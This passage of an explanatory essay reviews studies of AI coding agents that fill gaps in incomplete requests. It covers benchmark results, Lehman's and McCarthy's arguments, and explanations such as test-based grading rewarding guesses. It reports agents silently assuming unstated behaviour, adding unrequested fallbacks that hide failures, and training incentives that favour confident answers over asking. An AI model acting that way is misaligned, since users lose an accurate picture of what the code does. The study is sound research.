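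The tasks contain 1,131 gaps. In 42% of them, a value is missing. For example, one request asks for the number of "quick pit stops" without saying how short a stop must be. Another 36% are ambiguous, as in a request for countries in the Middle East, a region that people define differently. The remaining 22% are contradictions. One request concerns schools in northern California but names schools in the south. A contradiction gives the model too much information, but it still leaves a gap because the code can follow only one of the two statements.

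The effect of missing information depends on what it concerns. *AM-Bench* (2026) compared agents that had full instructions with agents whose instructions were incomplete or ambiguous. When the problem was in the context, such as where to find the data, agents used an average of 66,600 more tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) with no gain in success. The researchers think that locating and comparing possible data sources may explain part of the extra work. When the problem was in the constraints, task completion fell by only 2.1 percentage points, but compliance fell by 73 points. An agent has to look for a missing data source to finish the job, but it can finish without discovering that a constraint exists.

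*RealSWE* (2026) describes how an agent can fill in a missing detail by asking the user or by inferring the answer from the request and the repository. Which works better depends on the question. Vijayvargiya and colleagues give "What is the internal state of the cache manager?" as an example of a question that typical users cannot answer. The agent would do better to inspect the running program. But *RealSWE* notes that users may also leave out the behaviour they want because it is unclear to them too, in which case somebody has to decide on the behaviour before there is an answer to find.

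*TestJack* (2026) tries to measure whether a request implies an unstated requirement. It classes the requirement as inferable if most models implement it, and as ambiguous otherwise. This measure is rough, since agents sometimes recognize a requirement but skip it because no test rewards them for it. Agreement between answers also doesn't prove that the request has only one reading, because a model can settle on the same wrong reading every time, as *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) points out.

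### Whether a complete list is possible

Meir Lehman, a computer scientist who studied how large programs change over time, argued that no complete list of assumptions can exist for software that deals with the real world. He called this E-type software. *An Approach to a Theory of Software Evolution*, by Lehman and Ramil, defines it as programs that solve a problem in a specified part of the world. The daily-sales function fits this definition.

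Lehman and Ramil (2003) argue in *Software Evolution* that a finite program rests on an unlimited number of assumptions. They reason that the world has an unlimited number of properties, which keep changing, while a specification and a program can deal with only a limited number of them. Each property that the developers leave out involves at least one assumption, if only that the property makes no difference.

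Some of these assumptions will be false or become false, and nobody can know in advance which ones. Lehman concluded that nobody can guarantee that such a program will go on working satisfactorily. He called this the software uncertainty principle, which Middlesex University, where he later worked, dates to 1988. One of the paper's examples is London's computerized ambulance dispatch system, which failed in 1992. Its developers had overlooked that drivers could not operate a complicated interface while driving.

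Lehman and Ramil argue this informally and leave a formal proof for later. They arrive at an unlimited number of assumptions partly by counting everything the program ignores. The daily-sales function ignores the colour of the shop's door, but few people would call that an assumption. Under Wu's stricter definition, the colour would count only if some other program that met the request behaved differently because of it.

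Even so, the stricter definition doesn't produce a finite list of assumptions. The daily-sales function relies on the server's clock having been right and on nobody having entered an order twice. A version that checked for either problem would still report total sales per day, but would give different results when the problem occurred. One can keep thinking of further checks like these.

John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence research, met a similar difficulty when he tried to express common sense in formal logic. A rowboat will carry people across a river if it has oars and rowlocks that are unbroken and fit each other. Somebody can always think of another condition to add to the list. McCarthy called this the qualification problem.

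McCarthy's 1980 paper illustrates this with a well-known puzzle, in the section *Missionaries and Cannibals*. Three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. McCarthy imagines someone proposing to walk half a mile upstream to a bridge. The puzzle neither mentions a bridge nor rules one out. If the questioner excludes bridges, this person suggests a helicopter. If the questioner gives up and explains the intended solution, they object that the boat might leak or have no oars. Adding each exception to the puzzle does not help, because there is always another.

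McCarthy proposed a form of reasoning called circumscription. For example, a reasoner might start from the rule that a boat can cross a river unless something prevents it. If the known facts don't require an obstacle, the reasoner concludes that there is none. Unlike in ordinary logic, a new premise can remove a conclusion, so learning that the boat leaks would remove the conclusion that it can cross. Some people had suggested using probabilities instead. McCarthy replied that we usually settle on the normal interpretation before a bridge or a sea monster has occurred to us, so we haven't given either a probability.

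Whether a solver may assume that something unmentioned is absent depends on where the problem comes from. By convention, a puzzle contains everything relevant that common sense does not supply, so the solver of a river-crossing puzzle may infer that there is no bridge. McCarthy wrote that at a real river the same inference is only "a rule of conjecture". *Circumscription* explains that a program could act on the conjecture at once or look for more facts first. Programming exercises are close to puzzles. If an exercise on adding up sales does not mention refunds, a solver can fairly ignore them, but a real shop may give refunds even if the manager's request does not mention them.

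Lehman and Ramil accepted that total control of assumptions is "not possible" in practice, but still advised developers to record as many as they could. They wanted independent teams to question the recorded assumptions, and wanted them reviewed again whenever the specification, the program or its surroundings changed, because a true assumption can later become false.

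## How often generated code fits its file but not its repository

Nobody can list every assumption behind a program, but some false ones are easy to detect. If new code reads a setting that the project never defines, or imports a package that doesn't exist, a tool can find the mismatch by comparing the code with the rest of the repository. The tool needs no information about what the user wanted.

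In *The Patchwork Problem in LLM-Generated Code*, Mothukuri and Parizi (2026) built a tool to detect mismatches between generated code and its repository, and counted them in code from two language models. A patch is a set of changes to a repository, and the title refers to patches that are each well formed but do not fit together. The paper defines eight kinds of failure. Each breaks an invariant that a program can check without running the code, using graphs that record, for example, which file imports which and which settings the project declares.

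| Kind of failure | Invariant that the code breaks | Findings in 336 test attempts | Findings in 43 AI-built repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | Files that the code opens exist, functions return what they declare, and data models have the fields that other code reads | 29 | 270 |
| Cross-file contracts | A module supplies every field that another module expects from it | 18 | 5 |
| Configuration | The project declares every setting that the code needs | 12 | 148 |
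| Dependencies | The project lists every outside package that the code imports | 3 | 474 |
| Phantom internal functions | Calls match the functions that the project really has | 3 | 177 |
| Names | Every name refers to something that exists | 2 | 62 |
| Control flow | The program can reach all of its code | 0 | 16 |
| Security | Sensitive routes have the same login check as their neighbours | 0 | 0 |

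The zeros for security are weak evidence. The detector groups related routes (addresses to which a web application responds) and looks for one without the usual login check. It reports a missing check only if at least 90% of the group has it, so a group needs at least ten routes before the detector can report a single unguarded one. It would miss an unguarded payment route in a group of five. Mothukuri and Parizi also attribute the zero in the AI-built repositories to the fact that most of those projects apply one login check to the whole application.

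### Finding a setting that nobody declared

The configuration detector looks for environment variables, which are named settings that a program receives from the computer it runs on, such as a password or the address of a database. Suppose a model adds refund emails to the shop's website and writes this line:

```python
server = os.environ["MAIL_HOST"]
```

The generated line looks up a setting called `MAIL_HOST`, but the shop's configuration calls it `SMTP_SERVER`. The line is valid Python, and a type checker accepts any string as the name. A test also passes if it sets `MAIL_HOST` itself. On the real website, the code fails when it tries to send a refund email.

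The detector works in four steps:

1. It lists every place where the new code reads an environment variable without allowing for its absence.
2. It removes the reads that the code protects in some other way, for example by first checking that the variable exists or by catching the error.
3. It collects the names of all variables in the project's configuration files.
4. It reports each remaining read whose name is not in that collection.

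A finding means that the files the tool searched do not declare the variable, but the program may still run, because an administrator may have set the variable directly on the server. One of the 43 AI-built repositories, a web application called hypertropher-app, passed a strict type check and a security scan, but the tool reported 11 failures in its 72 files. Seven of the failures concern four undeclared variables for a database service and a map service. Developers usually keep files with real passwords out of public repositories, so the application's author may well have had all four variables on their own machine.

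### 67 failures in 336 attempts

For the controlled test, Mothukuri and Parizi took 60 tasks from the history of ten open-source projects in Python and TypeScript. Thirty tasks involved one file, 20 involved several, and ten were cross-cutting, meaning they spanned different layers of the project, such as its configuration, routes and data definitions. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the code.

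The tool found 67 failures. Strict type checkers caught two, both in functions that did not always return their declared type. The type checkers, the tests, two security scanners and a set of simple text searches all missed the other 65.

The 67 failures include only faults the tool was built to detect, and its designers made several of the detectors specifically for faults that existing tools miss. The result therefore does not show that 97% of all faults in generated code escape ordinary checks. The failures occurred in only 42 attempts, and the tool found nothing wrong in seven attempts out of eight.

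The two models failed about equally often, GPT-4o in 13.0% of attempts and Claude in 11.8%, but in different ways. GPT-4o produced all 18 broken cross-file contracts and every failure that involved imports, while Claude produced 22 of the 29 resource failures.

The paper gives an "incidence" of 44.6% for cross-cutting tasks, 16.1% for single-file tasks and 13.4% for multi-file tasks. These figures must be failures per 100 attempts, not the percentage of attempts that failed. They match 25 failures in 56 attempts, 27 in 168 and 15 in 112, which add up to all 67 failures, but only 42 attempts had any failures, so some had more than one. Cross-cutting tasks had nearly three times as many failures per attempt as single-file tasks, but there were only ten cross-cutting tasks. Multi-file tasks had slightly fewer failures per attempt than single-file tasks, so the number of files alone does not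 seem to make a task risky.

### Why more context did not lower the count

Each model received one of four amounts of context. As the amount increased, the number of clashes with the project rose from 8 to 17 to 24, then fell to 18. The number of attempts also differed between the amounts, because 24 of the tasks went only to GPT-4o and only with the two smaller amounts of context.

| Files in the prompt | Attempts | Failures | Failures per 100 attempts | Resource failures | All other failures |
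|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, only the task | 96 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 2–5 from the same directory | 96 | 17 | 18 | 8 | 9 |
| 10 that resemble the task | 72 | 24 | 33 | 13 | 11 |
| 5–15 known to be relevant | 72 | 18 | 25 | 8 | 10 |

The top two rows cover the same tasks and models, so they are directly comparable. Failures doubled when models were given nearby files, and almost the whole increase came from resource failures. A likely reason is that a model given only a task description writes self-contained code, whereas a model also given the project's files starts to refer to them and imitate their style. Code that imitates a carefully typed project gives the tool more to check, for example, because the tool checks a function's return value only if the function declares a return type. Mothukuri and Parizi did not test this explanation, but counting failures per reference or per declared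 type would test it.

The bottom two rows also share their tasks and models. When relevant files replaced merely similar ones, failures fell by a quarter and undeclared settings fell from six to none. The model could now see what the project called its settings. Context therefore helped when it contained the missing fact, while other files gave the model more to refer to but not the information it needed.

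### How far to trust the count

Mothukuri and Parizi checked all 20 findings in the configuration, dependency, phantom-function and name categories by hand and confirmed every one. The other 47 findings, 70% of the total, concern resources and cross-file contracts. For these, they repeatedly refined the detectors to remove patterns of false alarms, but left an independent audit for future work. Some resource failures also have little to do with the repository. For example, a function that sometimes fails to return a value is faulty on its own. The paper does not report how many of the 29 resource failures are of this kind.

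The survey found 1,152 failures in 35 of the 43 AI-built repositories it examined. It did not compare them with human-written projects, which also have undeclared settings and dead code. The dependency detector relies on a Python package having the same name in the code as in the public package index. This is usually true, but the package imported as `yaml` is listed as PyYAML, so the detector can raise a false alarm. It also passes its list of missing packages to the detectors for names and phantom functions, so one missing package can be counted three times.

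The study's greatest limitation is the age of its models. Both date from 2024 and worked from the files in the prompt, whereas a coding agent can search the repository for `SMTP_SERVER` before it writes the line about email. The study shows that these failures exist and that ordinary checks miss them, but not how often a current agent causes them.

### Constraints that reviewers raise

Newer studies use agents that can explore the repository. In many software projects, developers propose changes as pull requests, which maintainers review before merging them into the main code. For *SWE-Gate*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected requirements that reviewers had raised in real pull requests, such as keeping an interface compatible with older code. They transferred these requirements to other projects and built 303 repair tasks in 75 Python repositories.

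For each task, the researchers inserted a bug and wrote a functional test that checks whether the bug is gone and a separate test for the reviewer's constraint. In one task, a data library silently accepts data types that it cannot export. The functional test requires an error, and the constraint requires the error message to name the unsupported type. The researchers also wrote two repairs for every task, one that passes only the functional test and one that passes both tests, which proves that the two requirements are separate and compatible.

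Four models tried every task twice, once with the constraint in their instructions and once without it.

| Model | Fixed the bug, constraint withheld | Of those, met the constraint | Fixed the bug, constraint given | Of those, met the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.6% | 54.6% | 74.9% | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 71.6% | 50.7% | 61.7% | 64.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 70.0% | 54.2% | 66.7% | 64.4% |
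| GPT-4o-mini | 15.8% | 20.8% | 9.2% | 46.4% |

GPT-5.5 broke the constraint in 45% of its working repairs when the instructions omitted it and in 30% when they included it, so the omission accounts for about a third of the violations. Across all four models, 221 of 644 working repairs broke a constraint that was in the instructions. These failures do not come from implicit assumptions in Wu's sense, because the request stated the requirement.

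GPT-5.5 did worst on constraints that extend beyond the site of the bug. Its working repairs met 63% of the constraints that required a fix to cover related cases and 62.5% of those about releasing resources after use, compared with 82% of those about distinguishing a missing value from an empty one. These categories overlap, and some are small.

GPT-5.4-mini fixed the bug in 72% of tasks without the extra constraint and in 62% with it. He et al. suggest that the constraint may steer a model away from a simple repair that would have worked, but each model attempted each task only once per condition, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

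### Where failed fixes go wrong

*Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined failures in more detail, using tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problem reports from Python projects. The model changes the repository, and the benchmark runs hidden tests that the project's developers wrote for their own fix. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 each tried 100 tasks three times, and 243 of the 900 attempts failed.

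Three of the researchers read the records of these failures and assigned each one to the earliest step that went wrong. In 90 cases (37%), the model had found the right code but chose an incomplete or harmful way to fix it. In 71 cases (29%), it had misunderstood the problem. Another 17 failures (7%) came from overlooking a place that needed a change, and four came from mishandling a tool. The remaining 61 arose at the final tests, and the researchers attributed 40 of those to the tests themselves.

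Some of the failures clearly involve code that is correct in itself but wrong in its system. One task was to add an error-code option to every database constraint in Django, a framework for building websites. The models updated the central classes but missed a PostgreSQL-specific class in a different directory. Their patches worked with Django's default database settings but failed with PostgreSQL.

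In another task, users of the astronomy library Astropy wanted to save tables with extra header rows. Claude changed the code that writes tables but not the code that reads them. The library could then save a table correctly but crash when loading the same file, because it read the new headers as data. In both examples, the code the model overlooked was in the repository.

It is unclear from the labels how many of the 243 failures were of this kind, because an "incomplete fix" can be incomplete within one function or across several. The study also leaves out patches that passed the tests but were wrong in some other way.

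### Whether maintainers would merge the code

Maintainers know conventions and plans that no test covers, so their judgement is a better guide than tests to whether a patch fits. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, applied this standard to generated patches in its *Research Update* (2025), using 18 tasks from two large open-source repositories. It found that agents from early 2025 often wrote working code that was hard to use without changes because of problems with test coverage, formatting or general quality.

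METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) describes a larger study, in which four active maintainers of the Python projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches by five models. The newest model was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, from 2025. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged, and they did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They accepted only 68% of the human patches.

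METR used that figure, 68%, as its baseline. If maintainers would merge 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the benchmark's tests. The adjusted maintainer scores averaged 24 percentage points below the test scores.

That half does not measure how often code fails to fit its repository, because the maintainers could reject a patch for failing to solve the problem, breaking other code or being of poor quality, which included ignoring the project's standards. METR also warns against reading the result as a limit on what models can do. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise a patch after review, and better instructions might have prevented many of the rejections.

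Maintainers' scores rose more slowly than test scores from one model to the next, but this trend was weak and disappeared when METR counted only the models that had been the best of their time. *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (Sun, Ståhl and colleagues, 2026) compared Claude Sonnet 4 with Claude Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek R1 with DeepSeek V3.2. The newer models solved more of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, another subset of the benchmark. On the 71 tasks that both Claude models solved and the 56 that both DeepSeek models solved, automatic checks of code quality showed no clear improvement. The newer models' patches also used slightly more memory.

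This is weak evidence that quality has not changed. One of the two quality tools, CodeQL, gave both patches the same score in 66 of the 71 Claude pairs and 52 of the 56 DeepSeek pairs, so too few pairs differed for a statistical test to detect anything. CodeQL's warnings are also a poor guide to what maintainers accept. By its count, half of the developers' own patches made the code worse, compared with 5% to 15% of the models' patches. Neither tool measures whether a patch suits its repository, so Sun and colleagues leave that question open.

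### Tests that required what nobody had stated

A test can also fail because the task itself is flawed. SWE-Bench Pro is a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, with 731 public tasks. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), 23 engineers spent 404 hours checking and repairing the benchmark. They repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, together 66% of the total.

The most common defect, found in 247 tasks, was in the infrastructure that ran the tests. In another 141 tasks, the tests checked behaviour, names or files that the instructions did not mention. One of these tasks was to list the applications installed on a Mac. If the program could not read an application's name, the hidden test required the name of its folder without the ending, so `Sample.app` had to become `Sample`. The instructions did not mention removing the ending and said to keep names exactly as found. Agents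 reported `Sample.app` or an error text, and every attempt failed.

After the engineers added the missing rule, all five systems in the comparison solved the task, with the hidden test unchanged. For each repaired instruction, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor its solution wrote the code from the new text alone. The repair counted only if that code passed.

On the 642 tasks that remain, Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4%, Claude Fable 5.1 solves 99.1% and GPT-6 Astra solves 96.9%. The repositories are public and older than the models, so the models may have seen some of the original fixes in training. Even so, many failures on the old version clearly had little to do with the models' ability to write code.

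Poor tests can also inflate a model's score. Dan and colleagues discarded 33 tasks, mainly because their tests were too weak. In one task, the tests covered only the error cases of a new cache (a store of recent results), so a lookup function that never found anything would have passed.

### When the failure is the model's and when it is the task's

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a separate audit of the original SWE-Bench Pro and estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken. The auditors let AI agents explore each repository, partly to tell which gaps could be filled from nearby code or the project's conventions.

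Dan and colleagues used a stricter rule, which required the instructions to state any behaviour that the original fix had added and a hidden test checked, even if nearby code would have revealed it. Some of their 141 tasks may therefore have gaps that a careful agent could have filled by itself.

By OpenAI's distinction, the model is at fault for the missing PostgreSQL class, because a search of the repository would have found it, and for the 221 repairs in SWE-Gate that broke a stated constraint. The task is at fault for `Sample.app`, and when its test rejects a difference that has no effect. For example, in a Django task that Jiang and colleagues describe, a model stored the maximum length of a text field as text, such as "150", rather than as a number. Both produce the same web page, but the test accepted only the number.

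The withheld constraints in SWE-Gate are harder to judge because He et al. checked that each one suited its new repository, but not that a developer could have worked it out from the code. GPT-5.5 broke a withheld constraint in 45% of its working repairs, and some of those repairs may be reasonable answers to an incomplete request.

In another Django task, the problem report mentioned a crash with a `TypeError`, one of Python's standard errors, and the models handled it. The hidden test also required them to handle a `ValueError`, which the report did not mention. Jiang and colleagues blame the test. But when they warned the models that problem reports can be incomplete and that tests may check more than the report describes, all three handled both errors. By their account, the warning did not name the second error, so the models were able to identify it but had not been prompted to check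 for it.

Generated code can be wrong for its project even when it follows the instructions. Chong, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?*, asked three older or smaller models for a C function that counts the elements of an object, or returns 0 if its input is not an object. All three versions returned 0 in that case, but the project's developer, who had written the same description, returned −1. Each version also used a function or field that the project did not have, an error that could not have gone unnoticed because the compiler rejected all three.

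If nobody told the model about the rule, the model may not be at fault, but a program that lists `Sample.app` is still wrong for a user who needs `Sample`. The agents in these benchmarks had nobody to ask, though some other benchmarks allow questions. An agent in real use can ask, or at least tell the user which rule it chose.

The score of 99.4% therefore measures what a model can do after engineers have found and filled the gaps in its instructions. The manager who asks for total sales per day has no second engineer to try out the request first. That situation is closer to the test without the constraints, where GPT-5.5 both fixed the bug and met the reviewer's requirement in 41% of tasks.

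## Why models fill gaps without saying so

Andrej Karpathy, who had worked on AI at OpenAI and Tesla, posted *LLM Coding Notes* on X on 26 January 2026. He wrote that within a few weeks he had gone from writing about 80% of his code by hand or with autocomplete to leaving about 80% to agents. The agents no longer made simple syntax errors. Their most common fault was that they "make wrong assumptions on your behalf and just run along with them", without asking questions or pointing out inconsistencies. *There is no skill in AI coding*, a blog post that quotes the passage, also includes his remark that a few simple lines in the agent's file of standing instructions had not cured this, although a planning mode helped.

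This is one programmer's impression, not backed by counts, and the models have changed since. But *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026), a study of ordinary conversations from November, still describes current models as answering by default when a request is incomplete.

Researchers and programmers have offered at least five explanations, and several could be true at once. Some explain why a model guesses wrong but not why it doesn't mention that it guessed.

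### The fact is outside what the model has read

A model cannot write code that accounts for a fact found only in a file it never opened or known only to a colleague. If this explains the failures, they should cluster where the needed fact is far from the line being changed, and supplying the fact should remove them.

*AI Can Find the Code. It Didn't Know How the System Worked* describes how Wespiser ran into this problem when using an agent to add a small warning panel. Thousands of people had contributed to the repository since George W. Bush's presidency. The agent made its changes in the right place, but they were based on mistakes about how the application redraws its pages and connects its components.

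Wespiser then ran a small trial on Jenkins, a two-million-line program that builds and tests other software. For each of 21 old bugs, Wespiser restored the code from before the fix, added the test that came with the fix, and gave the bug to Claude Sonnet 4.6. The model fixed 13 bugs when given a full description that named the files to change, and 12 when given only the text from the bug tracker. The newer Claude Opus 4.7 fixed 13 from the bug tracker text alone. Neither model fixed the other eight.

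One of those eight involved deleting a build while it was still running. The agent added a check to the command that users type, but Jenkins has other ways to delete a build, and the patch left those unprotected. The developers' own fix put the check in the function that every deletion method calls.

Naming the files changed the result for only one bug, which could be chance. Wespiser concludes that the models could find the code but did not understand the system around it. But the trial never supplied that understanding, so it cannot show that supplying it would have helped. The new test was also in the repository before the model started, so the model may have been able to read some of what it lacked.

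Other experiments supplied the missing fact. Dan and colleagues, for example, wrote the `Sample.app` rule into the instructions, and all five systems then solved the task. *AM-Bench* estimates the effect of giving agents the information they ask for. Answers about an unclear goal would raise task completion by about 15 percentage points, and answers about context by 8. Answers about constraints would raise compliance by only 4.5 points, a small part of the 73 points that agents lose when the constraints are unclear. A likely reason is that agents seldom ask about a constraint if nothing hints that it exists.

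There is experimental evidence that missing facts cause wrong code. This does not explain why models fill gaps without saying so, because a developer who lacks a fact can ask for it, or guess and say that it is a guess.

### The usual choice in an unusual system

Sometimes a model goes wrong even when the fact it needs is in the repository. Karpathy described such a case to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He had just written nanochat, a repository of about 8,000 lines that covers every step of building a small ChatGPT. Nanochat trains its model on eight processors, which have to keep sharing the adjustments that each one calculates. PyTorch, a widely used library, has a standard component for this, but Karpathy had written his own routine. The coding agents kept trying to replace his routine with the standard component. They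 also added error handling that he didn't want.

Nanochat was unlike most code on the internet, but its custom routine was in the repository, where the models could have read it. Karpathy blamed their "memory from all the typical ways of doing things".

That diagnosis fits the way developers build these models. They first train a model to predict the next piece of text across a vast collection of documents. Where the text so far leaves several continuations open, the model gives most weight to the kind that was commonest in similar documents. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, express the consequence as a sum over everything the user might have meant:

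P(R | C) = Σ P(R | I) × P(I | C)

Here C is the conversation so far, I is one possible intention and R is the model's reply. P(R | I) is the probability of that reply given the intention, and P(I | C) is the probability the model assigns to the intention given the conversation. A model can carry out each intention very well and still fail because it assigns high probability to the wrong one.

Suppose 80% of the shops that ask for sales per day can use the date in the database, and 20% need the local date. The manager's request fits both. A model that always picks the likelier reading is right for 80 shops in 100. The shop in New York is one of the other 20, and the model will probably make the same mistake if asked again. A larger model might learn the percentages more exactly, but it still couldn't tell from the request which date the shop needed.

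If this explanation is right, errors should tend towards common practice, recur across attempts and affect unusual systems most. The closest experiment tested research agents, which search for documents and write long reports. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) took detailed research questions and made vaguer versions, for example by deleting a place or period or replacing a technical term with an everyday one. Three agents answered both versions. When the questions were vaguer, fewer of the agents' search words came from the question, and more could not be traced to the question, earlier searches or the documents found. The researchers attribute these untraced words to the models' training. Citations supported the reports about as well as they did for the detailed questions, but the reports met the original need less well.

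The experiment varied only the wording of the questions, so it shows that missing details change what agents search for. The claim that common practice fills the gaps is an inference, because a word with no visible source could also come from reasoning about the topic. For code, the evidence is mainly anecdotes such as Karpathy's.

Learning to predict text might also partly explain why models don't mention the gaps they fill. Public repositories hold mostly finished code, which rarely contains questions about what somebody meant. But this is conjecture, and developers train models further after the text-prediction stage, which could easily teach them to ask.

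### A test gives no points for a question

Some of that further training uses reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can grade. On a coding task, the model might earn 1 point if its code passes the hidden tests and 0 if it fails. Suppose the instructions leave out a rounding rule, and the model's best guess has a 30% chance of matching the tests.

- Guessing earns 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3 points on average.
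- Stopping to ask earns 0.

The guess would still come out ahead if its chance were 1%.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) calls grading binary if every reply scores 0 or 1 and a reply that declines to answer, such as "I don't know", always scores 0. Under binary grading, declining is never the best choice, however unsure the model is. The paper examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine, including SWE-bench, used binary grading. It notes that binary grading gives no credit for asking for clarification either.

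They propose to tell the model that it should answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and to take off t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A guess with a chance p of being right then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. Declining still scores 0, so it now beats a weak guess:

| Threshold t | Points off for a wrong answer | Expected score, 30% guess | Expected score, 80% guess |
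|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 1 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 75% | 3 | −1.8 | 0.2 |
| 90% | 9 | −6.0 | −1.0 |

Karpathy's description of reinforcement learning in the interview with Patel suggests how such an incentive could become a habit. A model makes hundreds of attempts at a problem, and training strengthens every step of the attempts that ended in the right answer, including the poor steps. If 30 attempts in 100 guess the rounding rule correctly, training reinforces the unannounced guess along with the good code around it, while an attempt that stopped to ask counts as a failure.

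The sum is about benchmark scores, and a benchmark affects a model's behaviour only if developers train the model on similar tasks or keep whichever training methods raise the score. Kalai and colleagues also exclude errors that depend on what the user had in mind, such as misreading a question about phones that the user meant to be about landlines. Their account of how errors arise during text prediction therefore doesn't cover the manager's "day", although the sum about guessing applies to it.

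The programmer Sean Goedecke has a related suspicion about fallbacks, simpler methods that take over when the main one fails. He writes in *AI coding agents rely too much on fallbacks* that an agent asked to group a wiki's pages by topic with an established clustering method will usually add a cruder grouping, such as an alphabetical one, in case the method fails. The user may then never find out whether the clustering works. The agent has made an implicit assumption, in Wu's sense, that a poor answer is better than an error message.

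Goedecke's "best guess" is that code with fallbacks succeeds more often during reinforcement learning, so models learn to include them. Learning to predict text could also produce this habit, because much published code is designed to keep running whatever happens. Comparing the same model before and after reinforcement learning would help distinguish the two explanations, but Goedecke doesn't make this comparison.

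Experiments show that rewards can change how a model treats missing information. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) reports that plain reinforcement learning led models to detect missing information more often and to decline to answer more often. They still gave definite answers to some questions after recognizing that information was missing. The result shows that training can weaken the habit of filling gaps, but not that grading by tests created it.

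### Training on one reply at a time

Developers also train models on people's preferences. Typically, an annotator reads a conversation and ranks several possible next replies. If the user has asked about "football", one reply might answer for American football and another might ask which sport the user means. The direct answer can look more useful because the annotator ranks the question without seeing the answer it would lead to. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, speculate that this is why models tend to presuppose one meaning. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that annotators often prefer confident replies to hedged ones, and that models trained on their choices learn the same preference.

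A question improves the code only after the user answers it. Suppose again that a guess has a 30% chance of producing correct code, and that the user's answer would raise that chance to 90%. A grader who scores only the first reply gives the question 0 and the guess 0.3 on average. A grader who waits for the next reply gives the question 0.9 on average.

Zhang and colleagues let simulated users answer the models' questions, then judged the final answers. Training three small models on these judgments raised their F1, an accuracy score out of 100, by 4.4 to 5.6 points over training with a reward model built from preferences between single replies. Both versions always asked a question first, so the experiment shows that single-reply preferences are a poor way to identify useful questions, but not that they caused commercial models to stop asking.

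A model that has learned to give a complete answer at once should also struggle when the details arrive gradually. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on 600 instructions, including requests for Python functions and database queries. They split each instruction into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. On average, the models performed 39% worse than when they received the whole instruction at the start. GPT-4.1's score on the Python tasks fell from 96.6% to 72.6%. When given all the pieces at once as a list, the models kept about 95% of their original performance, so rewording the instructions explains little of the drop.

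The models often attempted a full solution too early and filled the gaps with assumptions. They then relied on that attempt even after the user supplied the real details. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they reply, did no better. Their replies were about a third longer, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions.

*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) reports that removing a model's earlier replies from the conversation restored part of the lost performance on mathematics problems. This is experimental evidence that an early guess does harm by staying in the model's input. A coding agent's guess also stays in the repository. *The 80% Problem in Agentic Coding* uses the term "assumption propagation" for what results when an agent misunderstands something early and builds a whole feature on it, and the programmer notices only several pull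 requests later.

Liu and colleagues dispute Laban and colleagues' conclusion that the models are unreliable. They consider an early guess a rational response to training that rewards helpfulness and penalizes evasion. They also argue that better training alone cannot solve the problem, because the user has left out information. As evidence, they point out that strong and weak models lose nearly the same share of their performance, which they put at about 60%. In Laban and colleagues' table, however, the models kept about 60% of their performance, so the loss is nearer 40%. The argument from missing information also fails at the end of these conversations, because a conversation ended without a correct answer only after the simulated user had revealed every detail.

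Training seems able to repair this. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) used a model's behaviour with the full instruction to teach the same model how to respond when the details came in pieces. Small open models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, then performed 92–100% as well with the details in pieces as they did with the full instruction. This is good evidence that training affects how models handle late details, but it doesn't prove that single-reply training caused the weakness. Using a detail when it arrives is also a different skill from asking for one that is missing.

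### Nobody there to answer

Many agents work while their user is doing something else. Karpathy recommends giving an agent criteria for success and letting it keep trying until it meets them, and *The 80% Problem in Agentic Coding* describes agents that succeed after 30 failed attempts. If the shop's manager starts an agent at closing time and it stops to ask about refunds, the manager will have no report in the morning, whereas guessing would produce a report that may be right.

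If models fill gaps partly because nobody is available to reply, the same model will ask more when somebody is. But the lack of someone to ask can't be the whole explanation. The agents Karpathy described did not ask, even though he advised programmers to watch them closely. Laban and colleagues' simulated user was present at every turn, and the models still answered too early.

An absent user may matter more during training. If a model practises on tasks where nobody replies, asking a question never improves its score, which is the same incentive as in the calculation above. This link is plausible but remains conjecture. The user's absence is also a better explanation for not asking a question than for not stating an assumption. An agent that works overnight can still end its summary with "days run from midnight to midnight UTC", and the manager can object the next morning.

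### An inability to see gaps or a habit of not mentioning them

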